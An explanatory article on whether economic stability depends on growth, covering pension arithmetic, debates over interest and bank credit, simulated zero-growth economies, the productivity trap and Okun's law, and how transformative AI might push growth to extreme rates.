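# Economic stability without dependence on growth, and what transformative AI would change

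## What growth, stability and dependence on growth mean

Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces. Rich countries have grown in most years since the Industrial Revolution, and public pensions, unemployment insurance and large government debts all took their present form during that time. Economists have long asked whether these countries could stay stable without growth. A newer concern is that artificial intelligence may make output grow several times faster than rich countries are used to, which could do damage if wages or jobs fall behind.

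### Measuring growth

Nominal GDP is the value of production at current prices, so it rises when prices rise, even if output doesn't. Real GDP removes the effect of inflation, and real GDP per person divides the result by population. If nominal GDP rises 5 percent in a year when prices rise 3 percent and the population 1 percent, real GDP grows about 2 percent and real GDP per person about 1 percent.

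Which measure of growth matters depends on the problem. Most debts are fixed sums of money, so a borrower's ability to repay depends on nominal income. Living standards depend on real income per person. Tax revenue and pension contributions come out of total income, so they suffer when the population shrinks. In *Growth dependence is an unsustainable design choice*, an essay for the Dutch bank Triodos, Stegeman notes that Japan's growth since 1991, adjusted for its shrinking working-age population, is not far behind that of the United States. But a government still has to service public debt and pay for elder care out of total output.

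Small rates add up because each year's growth builds on the last. An economy that produces 100 this year and grows 2 percent a year will produce 102 next year and 104.04 the year after. After 35 years, less than a working life, it will produce 200, and after a century about 724. At 15 percent a year, output doubles in five years and reaches about 133 times its starting level after 35 years.

### Four kinds of stability

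Economic stability is the absence of severe breakdown in output, employment, finance, and the political order that depends on them. Output is stable if production does not collapse, even if it does not grow. Employment is stable if people who want work can generally find it. Finance is stable if most borrowers can pay their debts and banks can keep lending. The political order is stable if governments change hands by accepted rules and without widespread violence.

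An economy can have one kind of stability without another. American output was unusually steady from the mid-1980s to 2007, while the debts behind the 2008 financial crisis built up. The recession that followed ended in June 2009, but unemployment kept rising until October, when it reached 10 percent. Egypt's economy grew about 5 percent in 2010, and President Hosni Mubarak fell from power the following February. Japan had a banking crisis and years of very slow growth in the 1990s, but unemployment never went much above 5 percent and the constitutional order held. Anyone who argues that stability requires growth therefore has to specify which kind, because evidence about one may not apply to the others.

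### Being forced to grow, and failing without growth

People who say that an economy "needs" growth may mean different things. One is that it has a growth imperative, which *Fear of stagnation* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017) defines at two levels. For the economy as a whole, it is a mechanism within the system that makes growth necessary to avoid crises, whatever anyone wants. For a single person, firm or state, it is outside pressure to increase economic effort or face "existential consequences", such as revenues that no longer cover costs.

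Richters and Siemoneit reserve the term "growth driver" for weaker pressures that encourage growth without threatening anyone's survival. A manager who expands the business to earn a bonus is responding to a driver. If the firm will go bankrupt unless it buys the same new machines as its rivals and sells more to pay for them, the manager faces an imperative. The line between the two can be hard to draw in practice, and their *Growth imperatives* (2019) treats coercion as a matter of degree, from free will to outright compulsion.

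Growth dependence is different from a compulsion to grow. An institution depends on growth if it stops doing its job when growth stops. A health service could decay in a flat economy, with waiting lists getting longer every year, even though no mechanism forced anyone to expand output. Conversely, competition could drive every firm in an industry to expand even though the country's pensions and public finances would have managed without the extra production. Dependence and compulsion tend to occur together in government, because ministers who expect pensions or jobs to fail in a flat economy have a strong reason to chase growth.

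Neither claim implies that growth is good. If a pension scheme would fail without growth, that may be a reason to keep growing or a reason to change the scheme. Stegeman thinks growth is no longer good, but his case against dependence does not rest on that opinion. Someone who regards growth as progress can still ask why a pension system should assume that growth will continue forever, since ageing populations and smaller workforces may slow it whatever voters prefer.

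### A definition in four parts, and a pension scheme

If "growth dependence" is left vague, people can disagree about it without noticing that they mean different things. In *It depends*, Janischewski, Bohnenberger and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers specify four things before calling anything growth-dependent: the system under study, the economic unit that is supposed to grow, what counts as growth, and which of the system's functions matter for human well-being. On their definition, a system is growth-dependent if it needs a positive long-term growth rate of the chosen unit to maintain all of those functions.

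One example is a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, in which this year's workers pay this year's pensioners. Each of the four points allows more than one reasonable choice.

| Part of the definition | One choice for the pension scheme | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | The public pay-as-you-go scheme | All income in old age, including private savings |
| Unit | Real GDP | Total wages, from which contributions come |
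| Growth | An average above zero over a decade or more | At least 2 percent a year |
| Function | Paying pensioners a set share of the average wage | Paying them that share without making workers poorer |

The last row matters most, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the scheme pays each pensioner half the average wage. To balance, the contribution rate must equal half the number of pensioners per worker. With three workers to each pensioner, the rate is 16.7 percent. This rate doesn't depend on the level of wages or their growth, so the scheme can balance indefinitely in a flat economy, provided that the ratio of workers to pensioners stays constant.

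If the population then ages over twenty years until there are only two workers per pensioner, the contribution rate has to rise to 25 percent. Without wage growth, a worker who earned 100 and kept 83 now keeps 75, a loss of about a tenth. If wages have grown 2 percent a year, the same worker earns about 149 and keeps about 111. Everyone in the growing economy is better off than before, even though the contribution rate has risen just as much.

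The ageing scheme is growth-dependent if its function includes sparing workers any loss, but not if its function is only to pay half the average wage. Leoni and Corlet Walker (2026), in *Report on Growth Dependencies*, agree that the same benign case, with a constant population, constant income and a fixed distribution, needs no growth. They argue that ageing creates a dependency, because without growth one group has to bear the adjustment as a real loss. They also record the opposing view of the pension researcher Wiman, that an end to growth does not change the demographic projections, so growth eases the problem of ageing but its absence did not cause it. Both views are right on the arithmetic. Wiman's is better for finding the cause of the problem, and Leoni and Corlet Walker's is probably the better guide to how angry workers will be.

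The choice of unit matters nearly as much. In the standard theory that Leoni and Corlet Walker use, the long-run return on pay-as-you-go contributions is *n* + *g*, where *n* is the growth rate of the labour force and *g* is the growth rate of real wages per worker. A funded scheme invests contributions in shares and bonds and earns their real return, *r*. GDP appears in neither expression. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital or land. If it rises, total wages can rise while GDP stands still, and total wages can also fall while GDP grows rapidly.

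Wiman's *Are pensions "growth-dependent"?* (2024) tested the main ways of financing pensions against several scenarios without growth. Every type of plan was growth-dependent when the end of growth meant lower interest rates, slower earnings growth and higher inflation, but none was growth-dependent in every scenario. The claim that pensions need growth is therefore too vague to be true or false without a stated scenario.

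The third row of the table can also be misread, because temporary problems can look like dependence on growth. When growth first slows, share prices may drop and some borrowers may go bankrupt because investors and borrowers had expected incomes to rise. Once expectations have adjusted, the same financial system might work well with zero growth. Such problems call for help during the transition, but they are evidence of growth dependence only if they last as long as growth is absent.

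### The stationary state and its modern relatives

A stationary state, in economics, is an economy whose output and stocks of capital and debt stay constant over time. The classical economists expected one to arrive eventually, and mostly dreaded it. Adam Smith assumed that most people in it would have little to spare. John Stuart Mill disagreed. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, he thought the stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition", and described the best state for human nature as one in which "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer".

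Mill set two conditions for a good stationary society. People would have to limit their numbers, or wages would fall, and the law would have to restrict how much any one person could inherit. If both were met, Mill expected well-paid workers, few enormous fortunes and plenty of leisure. Invention would continue, but better machines would shorten the working day, which Mill doubted they had yet done for anyone. He also thought that a country should not fall far behind its neighbours in production, for the sake of its independence, an exception that later advocates of zero growth sometimes overlook. The chapter describes what a stationary society could be like but does not explain how its banks or public debt would work. Economists have since tried to explain this by simulating economies with interest-bearing debt and no growth.

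Mill's modern successors hold several positions. Post-growth is the family of views that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. Degrowth, its most radical branch, calls for a planned and democratic reduction of ecological impact and inequality. Kallis, Hickel and colleagues stress in *Post-growth* (2025) that degrowth supporters see lower GDP as a probable result, not a goal. Agrowth, which the environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh defends, holds that governments should choose good policies whether GDP rises or falls. *Degrowth and postgrowth* (2026), a review that sorted 943 articles by topic, found no shared agenda beyond criticism of perpetual growth.

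Most of these writers came to the subject through ecology, where "decoupling" means separating GDP from resource use and pollution, which has little to do with stability. Kallis and colleagues distinguish relative decoupling, in which GDP grows faster than resource use or emissions, from absolute decoupling, in which GDP grows while they fall. Decoupling is sufficient if resource use and emissions fall fast enough to keep the economy within safe ecological limits. In their reading of the evidence, relative decoupling from material use is common, but nobody has found sustained absolute decoupling from it. The evidence on carbon emissions is more hopeful, since several rich countries cut them between 2005 and 2015 while GDP grew.

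Decoupling stability from growth is a separate problem from decoupling growth from environmental damage. A country could run entirely on clean energy and still have a pension system that fails when output is flat, or it could have institutions that work at any growth rate and still pollute heavily. The two problems are connected if environmental policy turns out to slow growth, because a country whose institutions don't depend on growth can carry out that policy and remain stable.

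### Very fast growth, and a test at three rates

An institution is growth-independent if it does its job at any plausible growth rate. Post-growth writers have mostly examined low growth. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, makes high growth worth examining too.

Definitions of transformative AI vary. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* considers a version based on output alone, in which AI makes gross world product grow 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a wider definition. Industrialised countries have long had fairly steady growth per person and a fairly steady share of income going to workers, and AI is transformative if it breaks either pattern. By this definition, AI could transform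 an economy without speeding up its growth much, by moving income from workers to owners.

The two changes could also happen together. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compilation of published estimates, includes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent. That result depends on the model's assumptions. According to a later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, wages under full automation may rise or fall, because output grows quickly while labour's share of it shrinks.

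Decoupling stability from growth thus means maintaining stability both at zero growth and during very fast growth. One test for both is whether a given institution would do its job at 0, 2 and 15 percent growth. Zero is the stationary state. Two percent is close to what rich countries are used to and serves as a control, since an institution that already fails at 2 percent has problems that a lack of growth cannot explain. The 15 percent rate comes from the extreme scenario in a working paper by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, so 15 percent is a stress level rather than a forecast.

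Growth of 15 percent would not by itself secure the pay-as-you-go scheme's finances. The scheme would have ample money if wages kept pace with output, but if total wages shrank, its contributions would shrink too, even during a record boom.

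## Whether debt and interest require growth

Mill did not explain how banks would work in a stationary state, and some later writers doubt that they could. Most money in a modern economy is bank deposits, which banks create by lending at interest. If borrowers can pay that interest only when the economy grows, then every rich country's monetary system requires growth, and reforming pensions or public budgets would not change that.

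### The argument from missing interest

The chemist Frederick Soddy published an early version of this argument in 1926, and critics of bank-created money have repeated it ever since. Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, quote Richard Douthwaite's claim that because almost all money bears interest, "the economy must grow continuously if it is not to collapse". The reasoning has four steps:

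1. A bank makes a loan by crediting the borrower's account. The deposit is new money.
2. The borrower owes the loan plus interest, but the bank has created only the amount of the loan.
3. Borrowers as a group therefore owe more money than exists, and can find the difference only if someone takes out further loans.
4. Borrowers can carry ever larger debts only if their incomes rise, so the economy must grow. If it stops growing, they default.

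The first two steps are accurate. *The Structure–Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* (Kimmich and Wenzlaff, 2021) explains that a loan adds an asset and an equal liability to the bank's books, and that the bank needs no prior savings to make it. The third step is wrong because people can use the same money more than once. The bank's interest is somebody's income, and if that person spends it, borrowers can earn it back.

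A small example shows how a firm can pay interest without growth. It simplifies a circuit that *The macroeconomic implications of zero growth* (Hein and Jimenez, 2021) sets out in algebra. An economy has one firm and one bank. In January the firm borrows 100 at 5 percent interest. During the year it pays 80 in wages, 15 in dividends to its owners and 5 in interest to the bank, which passes the 5 on to its own shareholders. Households spend the 100 they have received on the firm's goods, and in December the firm uses that 100 to repay the loan. It has paid the bank 105 over the year, although there was never more than 100 in existence, because the 5 it paid in interest came back as sales revenue and was used again to repay the loan. The firm can repeat this every year with constant output and a yearly profit of 15.

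The result changes if the bank keeps some of its interest.

| | Bank pays out all its interest | Bank keeps 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm borrows | 100 | 100 |
| Firm pays wages | 80 | 80 |
| Firm pays dividends | 15 | 15 |
| Firm pays interest | 5 | 5 |
| Bank pays its shareholders | 5 | 3 |
| Households spend | 100 | 98 |
| Firm can repay | 100 | 98 |

In the second case the firm is 2 short. Cutting its dividend wouldn't help, because its owners are also its customers and would buy less. Its profit is always 2 less than the dividend it pays, so if it pays no dividend it makes a loss of 2. To close the gap, someone has to spend 2 more than they earn, most likely by borrowing, which would raise total debt.

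Even then, the fourth step would not follow, because rising prices can lift borrowers' money incomes without any real growth. With inflation of 2 percent and flat real output, loans can rise from 100 to 102 in a year without growing relative to borrowers' incomes.

### Banks that keep their profits

Mathias Binswanger's *Is there a growth imperative in capitalist economies?* (2009) gives the best-known formal version of the argument on this second case. It models a pure credit economy in which production takes time, so firms have to pay for inputs before they sell anything. Firms as a group make profits only if the economy grows faster than some positive threshold rate. Below that rate they make losses and go out of business, which reduces demand for the remaining firms, and the economy spirals downwards. Binswanger concludes that a capitalist economy can grow or shrink but can't stay the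 same size for long.

The threshold depends on what banks do with their profits. As Jackson and Victor explain, it can fall to zero if banks pay all their profits out to households, as in the first column of the table. Binswanger rules this out because regulators require banks to hold capital, meaning owners' funds that absorb losses when loans go bad. Banks build up capital by retaining profits, which takes money that firms need to service their debts out of circulation.

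Capital rules make banks retain profits when their lending grows, but not in a flat economy. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its loans. With loans of 100, it needs capital of 8. If its loans grow by 2 percent, it needs another 0.16, which it can easily take from interest income of 5. If its loans stay at 100, it needs no more capital and can pay out all its profit. Since the profit it must retain is proportional to the growth in its loans, the rule can hardly be what makes growth necessary.

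Richters and Siemoneit (2016), in *Consistency and Stability Analysis of Models of a Monetary Growth Imperative*, make the same objection to Binswanger's model and others like it. These models assume that a bank's capital has to increase even when its lending does not. Richters and Siemoneit find no theoretical support for this assumption, and they also find the models' accounting inconsistent.

Loan losses are a partial exception. A bank that loses 2 on bad loans has to retain 2 of profit to restore its capital, even in a flat economy. But borrowers then owe 2 less, because the bank has written off the debt. This can repeat indefinitely, with a few bankruptcies each year.

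Binswanger (2015) defended the result by pointing out that Zsolt Gilányi and Reeves Johnson, two economists who had criticised parts of the model, had still found a growth imperative in their own versions. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one modelling detail, but it doesn't answer the objection about bank capital. Binswanger's model shows that banks that hoard profits in an economy that isn't growing would squeeze everyone else. That gives regulators or shareholders a reason to make banks pay the profits out, and no law of accounting prevents this.

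### A model economy with interest and no growth

People arguing about money often go wrong because they lose track of where a payment went. Stock-flow consistent accounting, which the British economist Wynne Godley did much to develop, prevents this with three rules. Every payment by one sector is income for another. Every financial asset is someone else's liability, so financial assets and liabilities together sum to zero. Every change in what a sector owns or owes has to match its payments during the period. In the example above, if the bank keeps 2, the books must show a firm that still owes 2. These rules ensure that no money appears from nowhere or vanishes in a model, but the model can still be wrong about how people behave.

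Jackson and Victor built a model to test whether interest-bearing debt makes growth necessary. It has households, firms, commercial banks, a government and a central bank, and its foreign trade is always in balance. They chose starting values typical of Britain or Canada. Output is $2 trillion a year. A fifth of that goes to investment, which is just enough to replace worn-out capital. Firms owe banks $3 trillion at 5 percent interest, which costs them $150 billion a year. Banks must hold reserves equal to 5 percent of deposits and safe assets equal to 8 percent of loans.

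The 8 percent is the minimum for banks' own capital under Basel III, the international standard for bank regulation. Holding safe assets is a different requirement, so the model does not test Binswanger's mechanism exactly. The difference probably does not matter, since the capital a bank needs also stays constant when its loans do.

With these values, output stayed flat for the whole run. It also stayed flat when Jackson and Victor tried interest rates on loans from 0 to 15 percent and various capital and reserve ratios. Only the tax rate that balanced the government's budget changed. When they then raised or lowered consumer spending at random by up to 2.5 percent each year, growth became erratic, but its long-run average remained about zero.

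A harder test was a sudden 5 percent drop in consumer spending, which lasted two years. What happened next depended on the government:

- If it kept its own spending constant and let the deficit widen, output swung up and down for some time and gradually settled.
- If it cut spending every year to balance the budget, incomes fell, tax revenue fell with them, and the next round of cuts had to be larger. The economy collapsed.
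- If it spent more when demand fell and less when demand rose, the economy recovered fastest. Jackson and Victor tried this countercyclical policy in a more fragile version of the model, in which firms reacted half as strongly again to changes in expected demand. Without the policy, that version went into ever larger swings and eventually broke down.

They also started the economy at 2 percent growth and slowed the growth of government spending to zero over a decade. The economy reached a stationary state after some large fluctuations. Countercyclical spending mostly removed these fluctuations.

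Jackson and Victor conclude that neither bank lending nor interest creates a growth imperative by itself. Their logic is sound, because one consistent model of an economy with interest and no growth refutes the claim that interest always requires growth. It is less clear how far the result applies to real economies. Firms in the model pay out all their profits except what they need to replace old capital, and Jackson and Victor note that relaxing this assumption would immediately lead to expansion. They also leave out prices, house purchases and population ageing. These choices are reasonable in a test of interest alone, but they remove most of the other reasons an economy might grow. Jackson and Victor still want to reform the monetary system, because they think bank-created money encourages speculation and excessive debt.

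### Compound interest and the problem of saving

In a stationary state, one person can save only if another spends more than they earn. In Jackson and Victor's starting values, households have $1,200 billion a year after tax. They spend $1,000 billion of it and save $200 billion, but they also spend $200 billion out of their existing wealth of about $5,900 billion, so their net saving is zero. Something like this would happen in a country where workers save for old age and pensioners spend their savings at the same rate.

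Zero growth is harder to reconcile with savers who re-lend their interest every year. Van den Bergh and Savin (2023), in *The role of interest in the unsustainability of growth*, use a simple accounting model of a lender and a borrower to study this. If the lender spends the interest, debt and output both stay constant. If the lender re-lends it, the borrower spends it instead, and output still stays constant. They conclude that simple and compound interest are both compatible with zero growth, provided that someone ultimately spends the interest rather than investing it in expanding production.

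The conclusion is correct for output, but it does not establish financial stability. As van den Bergh and Savin acknowledge, the debt in their second case grows exponentially. Suppose it starts equal to one year's output, and lenders re-lend all their interest at 5 percent. After 20 years the debt is 2.7 times yearly output, and after 50 years it is more than 11 times. After 62 years the yearly interest alone exceeds yearly output. Long before then, borrowers would have defaulted or lenders would have stopped lending.

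Ordinary growth would not prevent this. If output grew 2 percent a year, the debt would still rise by about 3 percent a year relative to output, and the crisis would come later. Only growth as fast as the interest rate would keep the ratio constant. If the compound-interest argument were right, rich countries would need 5 percent growth when loans cost 5 percent. They have managed with much less because people spend a large part of the interest they receive, and because defaults and inflation have reduced old debts.

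Hein and Jimenez show that an economy without growth can be stable only if each sector's income equals its spending, so that no sector saves on balance. Otherwise, one sector will pile up claims on another without limit. In the models that Richters and Siemoneit examined, the economy reaches a stationary state if people spend enough out of their wealth, and the higher the interest rate, the more they must spend. But in Hein and Jimenez's model, which is driven by government spending, the economy returns to its stationary state only if neither the interest rate nor spending out of wealth is too high.

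If people try to save more than others want to borrow, sales fall and firms lay off workers. In principle, a lower interest rate would discourage saving and encourage borrowing. Kimmich and Wenzlaff argue that in mature economies it can't fall far enough, because savers who earn too little on deposits buy land and other real assets instead. On their account, unemployment therefore persists and governments pursue growth to get rid of it, so the growth imperative works through politics. They think a tax on land could help to remove this imperative. Their argument is more plausible than the one about missing interest, and it implies that a country has to deal with excess saving if it wants to do without growth.

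### Minsky's debt cycle

A stationary state may be possible in theory but of little use if the first bad year ends it. Jackson and Victor's more fragile model economy had the same stationary state as the original, and stayed in it until consumers cut their spending. Economists therefore have to ask how an economy without growth responds to shocks, and whether it responds worse than a growing one, since growing economies have crises too.

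The American economist Hyman Minsky thought that capitalist economies produce financial crises without any outside shock. When profits are high, firms expect them to stay high and borrow to invest. Banks have few bad loans and are happy to lend. Debts rise faster than incomes, until some disappointment makes firms less willing to borrow and banks less willing to lend. Investment falls, which reduces profits, and firms that were safe a year earlier can no longer pay their debts. Once enough of them have repaid or defaulted, lending recovers and the cycle begins again. Rapid growth doesn't prevent these crises, because it encourages the borrowing that leads to them. The money now going into AI data centres may prove to be an example.

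Barrett (2017), in *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model*, was the first to compare growing and flat economies in a model of this cycle. Firms in the model have a benchmark for their debt, as a share of yearly output:

benchmark debt = *d*₀ + *η*₁*g* + *η*₂*π*

Here *g* is the growth rate of output, *π* is the share of output left as profit after wages and interest, and *d*₀, *η*₁ and *η*₂ are constants. If *η*₁ is 5, an extra percentage point of growth makes firms want 5 percentage points more debt. Firms move their debt target towards this benchmark, and their actual debt towards the target, at speeds that Barrett varied. Productivity either grows at 2 percent or doesn't grow. A crisis occurs when firms pay off debt so quickly that investment turns negative, and the simulation then stops.

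| Time firms take to close most of the gap to their target | Effect of growth and profits on desired debt | 2 percent productivity growth | Zero productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Strong | Stable | Stable |
| 2 years | Strong | Crisis | Stable, with swings |
| 16 months | Strong | Crisis | Crisis |
| 16 months | Weaker | Stable | Stable |

Firms' borrowing habits affected stability more than growth did. When firms changed their debts slowly, the economy was stable with or without growth, and in one case the economy without growth survived while the growing one failed.

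Workers in the flat economy had less stable employment but received a larger share of output. In one run with random changes in productivity, employment dropped to almost 60 percent at one point in 250 years. In a run where growth ended abruptly, it fell to 86 percent before recovering, and phasing growth out over ten years only raised the low point to 88 percent. With the settings in the table's first row, Barrett's equations give an average wage share of about 74 percent without growth and 70 percent with it, mainly because a growing economy has to set aside more of its output for new machines.

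Along with the higher wage share, a lack of growth means that firms' profits only just cover the replacement of old capital, so on average their owners get nothing. Barrett suggests treating owners' income as negligible or as part of wages, and notes that such a country might have trouble keeping its investors if they could earn a profit abroad. The example with one firm and one bank avoids the problem because the owners spend their dividends and the firm earns them back, whereas Barrett's firms pay no dividends.

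Another of Barrett's results counts against zero growth. Barrett's model is based on an older one by the economist Steve Keen, in which firms decide how much to invest by looking only at their profits. Barrett found no stable path without growth in Keen's version. The favourable results depend on firms also considering their debts, which is realistic for most firms most of the time but perhaps less so in a boom.

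### One hundred simulated centuries

Barrett's equations describe the economy in totals, so they can't show which firms fail or how one failure leads to another. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (Terry-Doyle and Barrett, 2025) simulates individual households, firms and banks that trade with one another. Some firms make consumer goods and others make machines. Households look for jobs and the cheapest goods they can find. Firms that run out of money go bankrupt, and the losses reduce their banks' capital, so the banks lend less. The model therefore generates Minsky's cycle from the behaviour of individual households, firms and banks.

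They simulated four scenarios, combining productivity growth of 2 percent or zero with a low or high appetite for debt among firms. They ran each scenario 100 times, with each run covering 100 years after a discarded 100-year warm-up. They counted a crisis whenever real GDP growth fell below −3 percent, and measured its severity by adding up the losses beyond that threshold.

| Scenario | Chance of a crisis in a given year | Average severity (percent of GDP) |
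|---|---|---|
| Growth, low debt appetite | 0.15 percent | 0.69 |
| Growth, high debt appetite | 0.46 percent | 1.08 |
| Zero growth, low debt appetite | 0.74 percent | 2.75 |
| Zero growth, high debt appetite | 0.66 percent | 2.44 |

In most years, output varied less in the economies without growth than in the growing ones. Unemployment was also lower and steadier, and wages took a larger share of income. Terry-Doyle and Barrett attribute the steadier employment to large firms, which dominated markets more when there was no growth and changed their workforces less often. However, prices rose faster without growth, and crises were worse and bankrupted more firms.

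Each scenario covers 10,000 simulated years. With low debt, the growing economy had a crisis in about 15 of those years and the flat one in about 74. Given how much the runs differed, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two high-debt scenarios had crises in about 46 and 66 years, a gap that might be due to chance. The difference in severity is large in both comparisons.

Part of the difference comes from the definition of a crisis. An economy that normally grows 2 percent a year has to fall 5 percentage points below its normal rate to cross the −3 percent line, while a flat economy has to fall only 3. The same shock can therefore count as a crisis in a flat economy and a mild recession in a growing one. Terry-Doyle and Barrett rejected the usual definition of a recession, two consecutive quarters of falling output, because it favours growing economies, but their own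 definition has a weaker form of the same bias. This bias can't explain the whole difference, because the higher rate of bankruptcy during crises points to real damage. A fixed line also has some merit, since a household that loses its income is no better off if the economy fell from a higher trend.

The comparison between scenarios matters more than the absolute numbers. American output has fallen by more than 3 percent in five calendar years since 1929, most of them in the 1930s, which is far more often than in any of the four scenarios. The two studies also disagree. Without growth, Barrett's earlier model had larger falls in employment but no more breakdowns, while the later one has steadier unemployment but more crises. Different definitions of a crisis explain some of the disagreement, but neither ranking deserves much weight.

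Terry-Doyle and Barrett deliberately left out government to observe the undampened instability of private markets. Their unemployed receive no benefits, nobody pays taxes, and no public spending makes up for lost sales when firms cut back. Rich countries have all three in real recessions, so adding a government would probably make crises milder at both rates of growth. It might help the zero-growth economy more, since the severe crises occur there, but nobody has yet run this model with a government. Jackson and Victor's results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on policy, since their model economy recovered with countercyclical spending and collapsed under strict austerity. Whether a state could afford large deficits without growth depends on its existing debt and the interest on it.

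Terry-Doyle and Barrett set productivity growth as an input to the model. This lets them compare two economies that differ only in productivity growth, but it means that a crisis can't slow innovation and a firm can't get ahead of its rivals by investing in better technology. The model therefore can't show whether an economy of competing firms would stay at zero growth without intervention. Discarding the warm-up years also leaves out the transition to zero growth, when borrowers would still owe loans they took out expecting their incomes to rise.

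Another restriction, which Barrett's earlier model shares, is that output stops growing in these economies because productivity does. If workers became more productive each year while output stayed flat, firms would need fewer hours of work to produce it, however banks and interest rates were arranged.

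## Jobs when productivity rises and output does not

If firms need less work each year, some people will lose their jobs unless everyone's working hours fall.

### The employment identity and the productivity trap

Productivity is output per hour worked. Output therefore equals the number of people in work, times the hours each of them works, times productivity. Growth rates of numbers that multiply together roughly add up, so:

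employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth − growth in hours per worker

If output grows 2 percent in a year, hourly productivity grows 1.5 percent and hours per worker fall 0.5 percent, employment grows about 1 percent. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show which changes cause the others. For example, firms that stop expanding may buy fewer new machines, and productivity growth would then slow along with output growth.

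If output does not grow, employment has to fall about as fast as productivity rises, unless working hours fall instead. Jackson and Victor (2011), in *Productivity and Work in the New Economy*, call this the "productivity trap". If productivity grows 1.5 percent a year for ten years while output stays constant, productivity ends up 16 percent higher and the same output takes about 14 percent less work. Either 14 of every 100 workers lose their jobs, or all 100 keep them and a 40-hour week becomes about 34.5 hours.

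| Yearly productivity growth | Work needed after ten years of constant output | Jobs left per 100 at 40 hours | Week that keeps all 100 in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 95 percent | 95 | 38.1 hours |
| 1.5 percent | 86 percent | 86 | 34.5 hours |
| 3 percent | 74 percent | 74 | 29.8 hours |
| 10 percent | 39 percent | 39 | 15.4 hours |

Workers on the shorter week keep their old weekly pay only if hourly pay rises as fast as productivity. If hourly pay stays the same and firms' owners take the gains, someone working 34.5 hours a week earns 14 percent less than before, and someone working 15.4 hours earns 61 percent less.

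### Keynes's 15-hour week

In 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that in a century people would work 15 hours a week and living standards would be four to eight times their 1930 level. If the same share of people worked, achieving both would have required productivity to grow by roughly 2.6 to 3.3 percent a year.

Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compares Keynes's forecast with what happened in Britain. Keynes was right about growth, since real GDP per person by 2011 was already just over five times its 1931 level. But he overestimated how far working hours would fall, as men's average week went only from about 48 hours to 35.

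One explanation is that higher hourly pay has two opposite effects. People can afford more time off, but they also give up more pay for each hour they don't work. Keynes seems to have underestimated the second effect. Economists have also suggested that new products and advertising created new wants, and that people spend more to keep up with others.

Crafts adds that people took much of their extra leisure in old age. In 1931 a 20-year-old British man could expect to spend 38.5 percent of his remaining waking hours in paid work, compared with 22.8 percent in 2011. Over the same period, his expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework rose 58 percent, which is probably more than Keynes would have predicted. Over two-thirds of that increase came in retirement. People also have a reason to keep working long hours before a long retirement, because they have to save for it.

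An economy without growth could absorb productivity gains without losing jobs if people took longer holidays or retired earlier, as well as working a shorter week. Earlier retirement would make pensions harder to fund, however, because there would be fewer workers to support each pensioner.

Higher productivity has not caused ever-rising unemployment so far. CORE Econ's economics textbook finds no long-run upward trend in unemployment rates, although average hours fell and a larger share of adults took paid work. But output was growing during that time, so this history can't show what would happen if output stopped growing.

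### Okun's law

People who think that jobs require growth often cite Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to rise when growth is low. The American economist Arthur Okun described it in 1962. Peláez-Herreros (2025), in *Unboxing Okun's Relation Between Economic Growth and Unemployment Rate*, estimated it again with American data from 1948 to 2024:

yearly change in the unemployment rate = 1.31 − 0.42 × growth rate of real GDP

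With 3.1 percent growth, unemployment stays constant. With 2 percent growth it rises by about half a percentage point a year, and with zero growth by 1.31 points. If this relationship held, ten years without growth would add 13 points to the unemployment rate.

This would be a bad forecast because the two numbers in the equation describe different things. The 0.42 mostly reflects booms and recessions. If nothing else changed, an extra 1 percent of output would reduce unemployment by about 0.9 percentage points. The actual effect is about half as large because firms adjust hours and productivity used to rise in booms and fall in recessions. Productivity has behaved differently in recent decades, and since 2008 unemployment has responded more strongly to changes in output.

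The 1.31 figure reflects long-run trends, which can change. Peláez-Herreros calculates that growth in productivity and the working-age population added 2.18 points to it, while changes in hours per worker and in the share of people who want to work subtracted 0.85. If the working-age population stops growing, and productivity growth also stops or is offset by shorter hours, unemployment need not keep rising in a flat economy. Okun's law is therefore not a separate reason why jobs would always need growth, because it combines the productivity trap with population growth and the effects of recessions.

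The growth rate that keeps unemployment constant has fallen. Okun's estimates for 1947 to 1960 imply a rate of about 4 percent a year, compared with 3.1 percent for the whole period to 2024. It has probably fallen further since, because immigration to the United States has dropped and the workforce is ageing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, cites research by the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, on how many jobs employers must add each month to keep unemployment constant. The number fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to slightly below zero in late 2025.

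In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Work was still not easy to find. About 28 percent of the unemployed had been looking for at least 27 weeks, which Lichtenberg reports is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Hourly pay had also risen more slowly than prices.

Output can also grow while adding few jobs. Bloomberg's *Unprecedented ‘Jobless Boom’ Tests Limits of US GDP Expansion* (2026) reported that forecasters expected American output to have grown 2.7 percent in 2025, although employment barely grew. The employment identity implies that nearly all of that growth must have come from higher productivity or longer hours.

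The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) attributes the apparent breakdown of Okun's law to the time firms take to hire and fire. Some analysts thought the law had broken down because unemployment had drifted upwards during several years of solid growth. When growth and unemployment were compared in the same quarter, higher growth did go with rising unemployment from mid-2022 to late 2025, the opposite of what the law predicts. The anomaly disappeared once the calculation included growth and unemployment changes in the two previous quarters.

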